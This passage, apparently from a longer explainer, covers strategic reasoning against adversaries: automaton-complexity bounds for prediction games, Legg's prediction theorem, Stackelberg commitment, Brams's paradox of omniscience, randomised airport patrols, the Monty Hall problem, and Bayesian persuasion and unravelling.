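If the reasoner knows the setter's machine completely, *n* states are enough. The reasoner builds a copy that follows the path the setter's machine takes as it loses, and plays the same move as that machine in each round. For example, the two-state machine described above switches after every loss, so a reasoner who alternates heads and tails in step with it wins every round.

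If only the starting state is hidden, the reasoner's machine can begin by assuming that the setter's machine started in its first state. If that is wrong, the reasoner either wins anyway or eventually loses a round. Because the reasoner knows the rest of the setter's machine, it can work out in advance when that loss would come and which state the setter's machine would then be in. The loss sends the reasoner's machine to a second copy of its states, set up for the next possible starting state. There are *n* possible starting states and *n* states in each copy, so *n*² states are enough. Makarov's calculations for machines of up to four states suggest that *n* might be enough, in which case hiding the starting state would require no extra states, but nobody has proved this.

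If the reasoner knows only how many states the setter's machine has, the number of states the reasoner needs can grow exponentially with that number. Some setters' machines cycle through *n* states as they lose, playing a repeating pattern of heads and tails. To win forever against one of these patterns, the reasoner's machine must settle into a loop that plays the same pattern. The loop needs at least *n* states if the pattern isn't a repetition of something shorter. Loops for different patterns can't share a state, because each state has only one successor after a win. For *n* = 10 there are 99 such patterns, counting rotations as the same, so the reasoner needs at least 990 states. In general, this argument gives a minimum very close to 2ⁿ states.

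In that argument, the reasoner already knows how the setter's machine changes state after each loss. It doesn't know whether the machine plays heads or tails in each state, and *n* of these hidden choices are enough to make the complexity the reasoner needs exponential in *n*.

Makarov also proves that 2ⁿ states multiplied by some polynomial in *n* are enough. Ben-Porath's older method goes through every *n*-state machine in turn and plays the best response to each until a loss rules it out. Makarov saves states by ignoring what the setter's machine would do after a win, since the reasoner plays to prevent one. Only the path the setter's machine follows while losing matters, and many machines share the same path. The reasoner's machine contains many copies of every path, joined in a random order, and jumps to the next copy after each loss. Makarov proves that at least one such ordering beats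 every *n*-state machine, but doesn't construct it.

| What the reasoner knows | States | *n* = 10 | *n* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole machine | *n* | 10 | 40 |
| All but the starting state | at most *n*² | 100 | 1,600 |
| Only *n*: minimum needed | about 2ⁿ | 990 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Only *n*: enough by Makarov's construction | 2ⁿ × a polynomial | 9.1 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Only *n*: enough by Ben-Porath's method | *n*^(2*n*+2) × 2ⁿ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴³ |

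The numbers in the last two columns only illustrate a result about large *n*. The figures for Makarov's construction come from setting *n* to 10 and 40 in a proof that isn't optimized to keep the polynomial small, so the true requirement could be far lower. At *n* = 10, the polynomial contributes much more than the exponential.

### Between breaking even and winning everything

Ben-Porath's theorem covers reasoners who gain almost nothing, and Makarov's covers those who win almost every round. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that the long-run average does not drop sharply when the reasoner has just under 2ⁿ states. A reasoner with around 1.999ⁿ states falls only slightly short of winning every round. The threshold is higher in games with more moves. In rock-paper-scissors it is near 3ⁿ, because each place in the setter's secret list has three options.

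For smaller machines, an information bound that Neyman and Spencer use gives a ceiling on success. Suppose the reasoner has 2^(θ*n*) states, with θ between 0 and 1. These states can hold at most θ*n* bits about the setter's *n* tosses. When *n* is large, the fraction *a* of rounds that the reasoner can win is then at most the solution above ½ of

*1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) = θ*

With 2^(*n*/10) states the ceiling is about 68%, and with 2^(*n*/2) states it is about 89%. A reasoner with half the memory needed to record the whole list might therefore win much more than half of the setter's pound. How close real machines can get to these ceilings is an open problem.

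A reasoner with unlimited memory can quickly find the setter's machine. There are *n*^(2*n*+1) × 2ⁿ possible *n*-state machines for this game, or about 10²⁴ when *n* is 10. Suppose the reasoner lists them all, crosses out those that don't fit the play so far, and predicts whatever move most of the remaining machines would make. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining machines, so the reasoner can lose at most 79 rounds in total against a ten-state machine and at most 471 against a forty-state one.

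The logarithm of the number of machines grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*. Neyman and Spencer report that an unlimited opponent wins nearly every round on average if the match length grows faster than *n* log *n*. Neyman conjectured that the opponent has no lasting advantage if the match length grows more slowly than *n* log *n*. If he is right, a setter could stay safe by replacing the secret machine often enough.

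Counting states also makes the gap between the players look wider than it is. A computer with *b* bits of memory has 2ᵇ states, so a trillion states need only 40 bits, or five bytes. Even the 3.7 × 10²⁰ states in the table fit into nine bytes. Anyone with a pencil could write down a cycle of forty moves and win from the second repetition on. Ben-Porath's setter is safe only if the secret list is much longer than anything the reasoner can store, which is hard to achieve against modern hardware. Fresh coin tosses protect the setter much better, and so do the secret keys of cryptography, which rely more on the opponent's lack of time than on lack of memory.

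### Legg's theorem on prediction

The same contest looks different when complexity is measured by program length. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers a predictor that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each next bit. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

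No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. The proof is a diagonal construction, which builds a sequence to defeat one particular predictor:

1. Run the predictor before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite of its guess.
2. Run it on the bit just written, and again write down the opposite of its guess.
3. Continue in the same way with the whole sequence so far.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. The sequence is 101010, repeating forever. This pattern is easy to continue, but the predictor gets every bit wrong.

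The program that generates the sequence contains the predictor plus a few lines to flip each guess, so it is longer than the predictor by at most a constant. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. If the predictor were much shorter than *n* bits, the sequence built to defeat it would have a complexity below *n*, and the predictor would have to learn it. But the predictor gets every bit of that sequence wrong, so it must be at least about *n* bits long.

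Legg also shows that a predictor about *n* bits long is enough, up to a term that grows like log *n*. Some programs of at most *n* bits produce endless sequences and others get stuck, and no general method can tell which ones will get stuck. But the predictor can have the number of endless programs built in. It runs all the short programs side by side until that many have written enough bits, then follows one that agrees with the sequence so far. Eventually, all the programs that still agree give the correct continuation.

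Randomising its guesses doesn't help the predictor, because the generator can estimate the probability of each guess and write down the bit that the predictor is less likely to choose. The predictor is then right at most about half of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Legg's theorem requires the predictor to be only about as complex as the sequences, while the automaton results require exponentially more states. This difference is mostly one of units. Legg's theorem measures complexity in bits of program, and the automaton results measure it in states, whose number doubles with every extra bit of memory. In both cases, a reasoner who wants to beat every possible opponent needs room for roughly as many bits as the opponent can keep secret.

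In the diagonal construction, the setter is a copy of the reasoner with the output reversed, so it is no cleverer than the reasoner. Building it requires access to the reasoner's program, which is a separate form of control. Legg adds that the argument still works if complexity includes computing time, because running the copy and flipping one bit takes only slightly longer than running the reasoner.

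A reasoner could also be a strong predictor without any mathematician being able to prove it. In any consistent formal system rich enough to express the claim, no true statement of the form "this predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*" has a proof once *n* exceeds a certain level, which Legg estimates is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable systems.

### Opponents who are not worst cases

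All of these results concern success against every opponent of a given size. Particular opponents can be much easier, as Legg's examples show. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if millions of random bits come first. A single short predictor also learns every sequence whose *n*th bit can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough *n*, so the sequences that require a long predictor are practically impossible to generate. But that short predictor is far too slow to use, because it runs an exponentially growing number of programs. A setter facing a real computer can therefore choose from many more sequences that the computer will fail to predict.

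Background knowledge helps the reasoner in the automaton game too. If the reasoner knows that the setter uses one of 100 particular ten-state machines, Ben-Porath's method needs at most ten states for each candidate, or 1,000 in all, compared with more than 10²⁴ for the full list. Designers tend to pick rules they can understand, which are a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A setter who wants the theorem's protection has to choose the machine at random instead.

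Charging for states favors the setter. In Hernández and Solan's model, each player's result is the long-run average payoff minus a charge for every state in the player's machine. Beating a fully hidden machine can improve the reasoner's result by at most a pound a round, so using 2⁴⁰ states is worthwhile only if each costs less than a trillionth of a pound. The setter pays for only 40 states. The paper doesn't settle which player does better when both choose their machines with these charges in mind, or whether a zero-sum game has a single equilibrium result in this model.

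People are easier to beat than random machines, because they are bad at producing random sequences without help. They often switch too much, since long runs of the same side don't look random. Suppose someone playing matching pennies switches sides 60% of the time and repeats 40% of the time. Heads and tails still come up equally often, so counting them doesn't expose the pattern. But a reasoner who always plays the opposite of this person's last move will match 60% of the time and win an average of 20 pence a round. A machine with two states can play this strategy.

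## Order of moves: commitment, and when foresight is a disadvantage

In matching pennies a player does best to hide the choice, but in many other games a player gains by choosing first and letting the opponent see it. The first player, called the leader, commits to a strategy, and the opponent, called the follower, sees it and plays a best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934 in a study of firms competing in one market.

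Suppose two firms sell the same product with no production costs, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If they choose their quantities at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one commits to making 6 before the other chooses, the other's best choice is to make 3. The price is then 3, the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. The follower earns 7 less than when they chose at the same time, even though it makes no mistake, so better reasoning wouldn't recover any of the loss.

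### A worked example

In the following game, the row player's result comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the row player picks Top, which is better by 1 whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out and picks Left, so the row player gets 2.

If the row player commits to Bottom, the column player's best response is Right, and the row player gets 3. The row player would then do better by switching to Top, which pays 4. But if the column player thought a switch was possible, they would go back to Left. The row player therefore gains the extra point from committing only if they are unable to switch.

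Committing to a random mixture is better still. If the row player commits to playing Top with probability *p*, the column player expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, and so prefers Right as long as *p* is below ½. The row player then gets

*4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p*

When *p* is exactly ½, this is 3.5, provided the column player, who is now indifferent, breaks the tie in the row player's favour. A row player who doesn't want to rely on that can set *p* to 0.49 and get 3.49. The column player gets about half a point, compared with a full point in simultaneous play.

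The column player must see the probabilities but not how the coin lands. If they saw the result, they would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and the row player's average would fall to 2.5.

The leader can sometimes commit to payments that depend on the outcome, as well as to a strategy. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies this case. Here, the row player could commit to Top and promise the column player 1 for choosing Right. That leaves the row player with 3, if the column player again breaks the tie in the row player's favor.

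### Why committing to a mixture cannot hurt

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) compares the leader's payoff with what the same player could get in the simultaneous game. In almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy has a single equilibrium payoff. That payoff is at least as high as the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where the two strategies are best responses to each other, as Top and Left are above. It is also at least as high as in any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

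In the Nash case, this is because the leader can always commit to their equilibrium strategy. The follower may have several best responses, but at least one gives the leader no less than the equilibrium payoff. The leader can adjust the probabilities very slightly so that the follower strictly prefers that response.

In a few games, exact coincidences among the payoffs make it impossible to break the tie this way. The leader's payoff then depends on how the follower resolves the tie, so the possible payoffs form a range. The published version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), covers these games too and shows that the range as a whole is still no worse than the range of Nash payoffs.

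Mixing matters because an open commitment to a single action can be disastrous, as in matching pennies. It also matters in games where committing to a single action already helps. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, coincidences aside, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, then that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. If they didn't, the leader would prefer some other action against that response, and could do better by mixing in a little of it without changing the response. This is why Bottom alone was not the best commitment above. If the leader's best commitment gives them more than any Nash equilibrium would, it must therefore be a mixture.

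### The paradox of omniscience

A player can become the leader without committing to anything if the opponent predicts well enough. Suppose that the column player in the example above correctly predicts the row player's choice with probability *p* and always plays the best response to the prediction. The row player expects 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from Bottom and 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from Top. Bottom is better once *p* exceeds ¾, so a row player who reasons this way gets close to 3 against a very accurate opponent, which is most of what a visible commitment would have given.

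In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), the political scientist Steven Brams described a case in which this puts the predictor at a serious disadvantage. He uses game theory to examine how a being with supernatural powers would fare against ordinary people. His main example of the "paradox of omniscience" is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the ordinary driver's rank first.

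| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Driver drives straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The argument needs four premises:

1. Both drivers rank the outcomes as in the table.
2. The predictor foresees the driver's choice without error and plays the best response to it.
3. The driver knows this.
4. The driver picks whichever action leads to the better result, given the first three premises.

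If the driver swerves, the predictor foresees it and drives straight, so the driver gets 2. If the driver goes straight, the predictor foresees that too and swerves, so the driver gets 4. The driver therefore goes straight, and the predictor has to swerve. The predictor gets 2, less than the 3 each would get if both swerved.

The third premise matters most, because the predictor is worse off only when the driver knows that the predictor will always adapt. A secret ability to predict can't hurt the predictor, since the driver will choose as they would have anyway and the predictor can only respond better. If the driver is cautious, the predictor even gets 4.

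The fourth premise is open to dispute. The driver's choice doesn't cause the forecast, so some philosophers hold that a rational person should treat the forecast as already settled. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) acknowledge a similar conflict in their prediction games, and assume that the player maximises expected payoff given the predictor's accuracy.

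The forecasts don't have to be perfect. If we treat the ranks as payoffs and the predictor is right with probability *p*, driving straight gives the driver 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and swerving gives 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so driving straight is better whenever *p* is above ½. The threshold is this low because a crash is scored as only slightly worse than backing down. If a crash is worth −100 and the other payoffs stay the same, the driver should go straight only against a predictor who is right more than 98% of the time. The paradox is much weaker when a mistake would be catastrophic and the predictor is good but not close to perfect.

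### How common the problem is

There are 78 essentially different games in which two players have two actions each and can rank all four outcomes without ties. In a note to *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams counts six that are vulnerable to the paradox, Chicken and five others. In all six, the opponent gets their best outcome and the predictor gets a worse one. In two further games, the predictor again does worse than the opponent, but the opponent gets only their second-best outcome. Both players would prefer another outcome, but the predictor's known foresight prevents them from reaching it.

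Six games in 78 is about 8%, though this is weak evidence of how often such conflicts arise in life. Brams and Kilgour also identify eight games in the same family where foresight has good effects. In these, accurate prediction leads both players to an outcome that each ranks best or second best and that is not an equilibrium in ordinary play. In three of the eight, the predicted player gives up an action that would be better whatever the predictor did, just as the row player gave up Top above. The predictor never ranks the result lower than the opponent does.

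Brams and Kilgour's treatment of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows the difference between the two groups. Many analysts have modelled the crisis as Chicken, with the Soviet Union choosing whether to withdraw its missiles from Cuba and the United States choosing between a naval blockade and an air strike. If that model were right and the Soviet leaders knew that Washington could predict their choice, they should have kept the missiles in place, because the best American response would have been to stop at a blockade. Brams and Kilgour argue instead that President Kennedy preferred a blockade if the missiles were leaving and an air strike if they were staying. A Soviet government that expected the United States to foresee its choice would then withdraw, because withdrawal led to a compromise, which it ranked second best, while trying to keep the missiles led to an air strike, which it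 ranked worst.

So foresight hurts players who would back down once they saw that the opponent would not, but it helps players who would rather fight at that point, provided the opponent knows they would. The historical case is only suggestive, because Brams and Kilgour inferred the rankings from what the participants wrote and said, and they concede that nobody can verify them.

### What the predictor can do about it

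The predictor can commit too. In Chicken, a predictor who visibly commits to driving straight will make the driver swerve, and will get 4. The predictor can also commit to making the same move the driver is going to make, which a player without foresight couldn't do. The driver then has to choose between getting 3 by swerving and 1 by driving straight, so both of them swerve.

Both policies involve a threat to crash, and both work only if the driver learns of the policy before settling on a choice. If the predictor foresees that the driver is already determined to go straight, carrying out the threat gives the predictor a payoff of 1, instead of 2 for swerving. A predictor who decides case by case will therefore always swerve in that situation, and the driver is counting on this.

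Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, made a more general objection in a 2009 online exchange. He argued that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. It should also never regret knowing more, because it can always play the strategy it would have played without the knowledge. On this view, an agent that loses because it is smarter has a defective decision procedure.

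The argument holds if only the agent's own behaviour matters, but in Chicken the opponent's belief about that behaviour matters too. A predictor who privately decides to ignore the forecast gains nothing if the driver still expects it to adapt, and the two may crash. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that an opponent who can't simulate you has no particular reason to trust that you are holding back. A player who visibly lacks the computing power doesn't have this problem. Yudkowsky was not persuaded that weaker players end up winning. He observed that if both players want to move first in this sense, probably neither will manage it, but he didn't claim to have a worked-out theory of what happens instead.

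Brams's own solution changes the rules. In his "theory of moves", players can keep changing their initial choices in response to each other until neither wants to move again. If the players are farsighted, the outcome in which both swerve becomes stable in Chicken. But he also found that six games are vulnerable to a second paradox, which further moves don't resolve. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, rejects the solution for games in their normal form, in which each player chooses once. He concludes that omniscience is a strategic asset in some games and a liability in others. His objection seems right for Chicken as usually described, since drivers who have collided can't move again. Brams's solution is more plausible for a long diplomatic crisis, where either side can reverse course.

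### An agent that simulates its opponent

Researchers on decision theory for AI systems have studied a closely related problem. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online discussion, quotes a version by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In it, a human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The program can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows only that the program is a very powerful predictor.

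The human reasons that the program would foresee a 9 and write 1, since a dollar is better than nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, while the program gets $1. Writing 10 would be riskier, because the program would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to cooperate.

The program in the example follows updateless decision theory, which proposes that an agent act on the policy it would have chosen in advance. One commenter suggested that the program could have chosen to always write 9. That policy would earn nothing against this human, who can't inspect the program and writes 9 because of a general belief about predictors, whichever policy the program adopts. Always writing 9 would help only if people came to know about the policy and wrote lower numbers as a result.

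Commenters disagreed about whether the example says anything about intelligence. One compared the human to a rock resting on a car's accelerator, which would beat any clever opponent at Chicken. Another replied that the rock's advantage comes from having nothing to lose, not from being stupid. A third said a player could get the same result by writing down a number, showing it to the opponent and leaving the room. The human also isn't really ignorant in the relevant way. The program predicts the human by detailed simulation, and the human predicts the program just as accurately from a single fact about it. But the program bases its choice on its forecast, while the human has found a choice that the forecast will support.

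The original poster also worked out a smaller version with an imperfect predictor. One player can take a safe dollar or demand two, and the demand succeeds only if the opponent foresees it and backs down. If the opponent predicts correctly with probability *p*, demanding two is worth 2*p* dollars on average, which is more than the safe dollar when *p* is above 50%.

### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

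The police at Los Angeles International Airport don't have enough officers and dogs to cover every road and terminal at once. In 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program developed by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The program treats the police as the leader and the attacker as a follower who has watched the airport long enough to know how often each place has a patrol, but who can't know where the patrols will be on a given day.

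An invented example shows why the probabilities matter. Suppose one dog team has to protect two terminals. An attack does 3 units of damage at the large terminal if it is unguarded and 1 at the small terminal if it is unguarded. An attack where the dogs are does none.

| Schedule | Attacker's best target | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate on a fixed timetable | large terminal, when the dogs are away | 3 |
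| Toss a fair coin each day | large terminal | 1.5 |
| Always guard the large terminal | small terminal | 1 |
| Guard the large terminal with probability ¾ | either | 0.75 |

With the last schedule, the attacker's expected gain is the same at both terminals, 3 × ¼ at the large one and 1 × ¾ at the small one. The police could publish these probabilities and lose nothing, however well the attacker reasons. Guarding each terminal half the time does worse than always guarding the large one, because it leaves the more valuable target exposed half the time.

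The real problem is harder because the police and an attacker may value the same outcome differently, and the police don't know what kind of attacker they will face. If there is only one known type of attacker, linear programming can find the best mixed commitment quickly. With several possible types, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. ARMOR used an algorithm designed to handle cases of the airport's size.

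The evidence for ARMOR's effectiveness is mostly indirect. Its schedules did better than evenly random ones in simulations, but its developers ran these using their own model of the attacker, with payoffs based on the judgement of security staff. The checkpoints also led to arrests and weapons seizures, which shows that they caught some offenders but not that the randomisation deterred anyone. Attacks on airports are too rare for a before-and-after count to reveal much about ARMOR's effect, and there was no matched control, such as a similar airport that kept its old schedule over the same period.

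### When it pays to move first

A commitment has no effect on an opponent who doesn't see it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is looking away has only made a crash more likely. Commitments to randomize are especially hard to observe, because an opponent sees only individual outcomes and has to infer the probabilities from them. An attacker who watches an airport for three days can't tell a patrol probability of 75% from one of 50%, and may choose a target that is worse for both the attacker and the police than the one they would have chosen had they known the probabilities.

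The opponent must also believe that the leader can't back out. Keeping a way to revoke the commitment makes the leader safer if the opponent has also committed, but it gives the opponent more reason to hold firm and wait for the leader to give in. The leader also has to commit before the opponent does. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, both commitments are credible and the drivers crash.

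Even a visible, credible and early commitment may be worse than waiting. Yudkowsky at first suggested that moving second always seemed a disadvantage, and asked for counterexamples. Others offered rock-paper-scissors and warfare, where a commander who knows the enemy's plan has the advantage. Moving second is also better in matching pennies. Foresight helps too in the adversarial offer, where a seller profits by predicting what a buyer will choose.

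The theorem about mixed commitments doesn't contradict this, because it compares leading with choosing simultaneously, not with following. When firms compete, either the leader or the follower can do better. When the two firms at the start of this section chose quantities, the leader earned 18 and the follower 9. Suppose instead that they sell slightly different products and choose prices, and that each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they choose at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one commits first, its best price is about 4.29, which earns it 32.1. The other then charges about 4.07 and earns 33.2. Leading is therefore better than choosing simultaneously, but following is better still. Von Stengel concludes more generally from a basic economic model of this kind that it is hard to explain how the players would settle the order between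 themselves, since they either both want to go first or both want to go second.

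## Information: what a perfect reasoner can still be led to believe

Moving second helps only if the second player can see what matters. An opponent who controls what the player sees can steer even a perfect reasoner without lying. The Monty Hall problem is a good place to start because people usually tell it with a host who has no choices to make.

### The host who chooses when to offer a switch

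In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's question about a game show in her column for *Parade* magazine. One of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat, and asks whether the contestant wants to switch to the other closed door. Vos Savant said to switch. She estimated that 10,000 people wrote to her, most of them to disagree, and close to 1,000 of the critics signed with a PhD.

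She was right if the host always shows a goat and always offers the switch. The first door hides the car a third of the time, and the host doesn't change that by opening another door, since he would have opened one anyway. The remaining door therefore hides the car two thirds of the time. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* spells out the assumptions behind this answer, none of which the usual wording of the puzzle states. The car is equally likely to be behind each door, the host must open an unchosen door with a goat behind it whether or not the first choice was right, and he picks at random when both of the other doors hide goats.

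The last assumption hardly matters. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3 whenever he can. If he opens door 3, the car is equally likely to be behind either remaining door. If he opens door 2, the car is certainly behind door 3. Switching still wins two thirds of the time overall and never does worse than staying. The assumption that he has to offer the switch matters much more.

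In July 1991 the reporter John Tierney played the three-door game at the home of Monty Hall, the longtime host of *Let's Make a Deal*. Tierney reported in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (1991) that they first played by the usual rules, and he won four cars in ten rounds by staying and eight in ten by switching. Hall then reread the puzzle, noticed that nothing in it obliged him to offer a switch, and suggested more trials. Tierney lost all ten. When he picked a goat, Hall usually opened that door at once and ended the round. When he picked the car, Hall showed him a goat behind another door and let him switch. In one of these rounds Hall offered him rising sums, up to $5,000, not to switch. Tierney took the offers as a sign that the car was behind the other door, as Hall intended, and switched to a goat.

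Let *a* be the probability that the host offers a switch when the contestant has picked the car, and *b* the probability that he offers one when the contestant has picked a goat. Given an offer, the chance that the first door hides the car is

*a / (a + 2b)*

Switching is better when this is below ½, which means when *b* is more than half of *a*.

| When the host offers a switch | *a* | *b* | Chance that the first door is right, given an offer | Wins by never switching | Wins by switching at every offer |
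|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Only after a goat | 0 | 1 | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Always after the car, half the time after a goat | 1 | ½ | ½ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Only after the car | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⅓ | 0 |

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant who never switches wins the car a third of the time, whatever rule the host follows. If the host offers a switch only when the contestant has first picked the car, no contestant can do better than that. One third is therefore the value of the game when the host only wants to keep the car. If the host must always offer a switch, a contestant who always accepts wins two thirds of the time. The freedom to withhold the offer thus lowers the contestant's best chance of winning from two thirds to one third, however well the contestant reasons.

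Persi Diaconis, a statistician and former magician, told Tierney that, strictly, nobody can answer the question without knowing the host's motivation. A contestant who had watched many shows could estimate *a* and *b*, and could win more than one third of the time against a host who offered the switch too often to contestants who had picked a goat. But a contestant who had learned the famous answer, always switch, and applied it to Hall would do worse than one who had never thought of switching.

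### A judge who makes no mistakes

Tierney misread Hall's offers, but a setter can also influence someone who knows exactly how the setter chose the evidence and interprets it correctly. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. It is Bayesian when the recipients understand how the information came about and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

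The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She wants the correct verdict and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. The judge knows the design, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly.

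With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and also for some innocent ones. If an innocent defendant tests positive with probability *x*, then after a positive result

*probability of guilt = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)*

The judge convicts if a positive test makes the probability of guilt at least ½. This requires 0.7*x* to be no more than 0.3, where *x* is the probability that an innocent defendant tests positive, so *x* can be at most 3/7. At that value, the test comes out positive with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 0.6. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

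| Investigation | Guilty people convicted, per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best design | 30 | 30 | 70 |

When *x* is exactly 3/7, a positive result leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. Lowering *x* to 0.42 avoids the tie, and 59.4% of defendants are still convicted.

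The judge makes no error. Half of the people who test positive are guilty, and everyone who tests negative is innocent. Her belief is ½ in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, which averages 0.3, the probability she began with. Bayes' rule always requires this match, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it imposes no other restriction, so the prosecutor can produce any spread of beliefs that averages 0.3. He can't make a correct reasoner overestimate guilt on average, but he can choose how often her belief reaches the point at which she convicts. His best design never takes a positive result above ½, because more convincing positive results would have to be rarer, and he would win fewer convictions.

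The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation. The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts in 100, the same number she would reach by ignoring the evidence and acquitting everyone.

If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 0.3/*t* of cases. A judge who demanded 90% certainty would convict a third of defendants. The prosecutor's best test would then give a false positive for one innocent defendant in 21, and the judge would be right about 97% of the time. A judge could therefore gain by credibly committing to a stricter standard than she would choose case by case, though she would have to be willing to acquit some defendants who are probably guilty.

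The prosecutor's advantage also depends on the judge having to pick one of two verdicts. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, and he wanted the fines to be as large as possible, no design would help him, because her average belief would still be 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the receiver has a limited number of actions, a sender benefits in nearly every case where there is some information he would want to share.

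The requirement to report honestly is strong, but the law sometimes imposes it. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. The model also assumes that the prosecutor fully controls what comes to light, which would be false if an unexpected witness appeared. It leaves out forgery, such as the false evidence that attackers plant for AI agents to read. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender does at least as well in their model as in any other communication game with the same receiver, so 60% is the highest conviction rate a prosecutor could get from this judge through any form of communication.

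### When silence gives the facts away

A reasoner can respond well to a setter who already has the facts and only withholds them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this situation in 1981, using models in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose a mechanic has scored a used car from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The seller can show the buyer the mechanic's report or say nothing, but can't forge it. The buyer pays a price equal to the score they expect.

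1. If the buyer treats silence as average, a silent seller gets 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing the report.
2. The silent sellers now have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A seller with a 3 does better by showing the report.
3. The remaining scores average 1.5, so a seller with a 2 shows the report as well.
4. Only the worst cars are left, and a buyer who sees no report should pay 1.

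Economists call this unravelling. The seller controls the evidence, but the buyer learns every score by assuming that any undisclosed score is the lowest possible. A buyer who stopped at the first step would pay 3 for cars worth 2 on average, so better reasoning saves the buyer money in this game.

People do not always follow this reasoning to its end. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the prediction in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then acted. Full unravelling would have led senders to disclose almost everything, but they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Senders who said they expected receivers to treat silence more generously withheld more, and on average senders predicted receivers' actions accurately. Many receivers were not sceptical enough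 about what senders had left out, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

The receivers' actions closely followed their stated beliefs, so their mistake was mostly in thinking too well of the silent senders. Feedback can correct that belief. In the used-car example, if a buyer pays 2.5 for a car without a report, sellers with a 1 or a 2 will withhold their reports, and the buyer will overpay by a full point on average. If the buyer learns the true score after each purchase, the price for a car without a report will drop to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 will start showing their reports. Buyers who rarely buy a car, or who never find out what was wrong with it, can't correct their beliefs this way.

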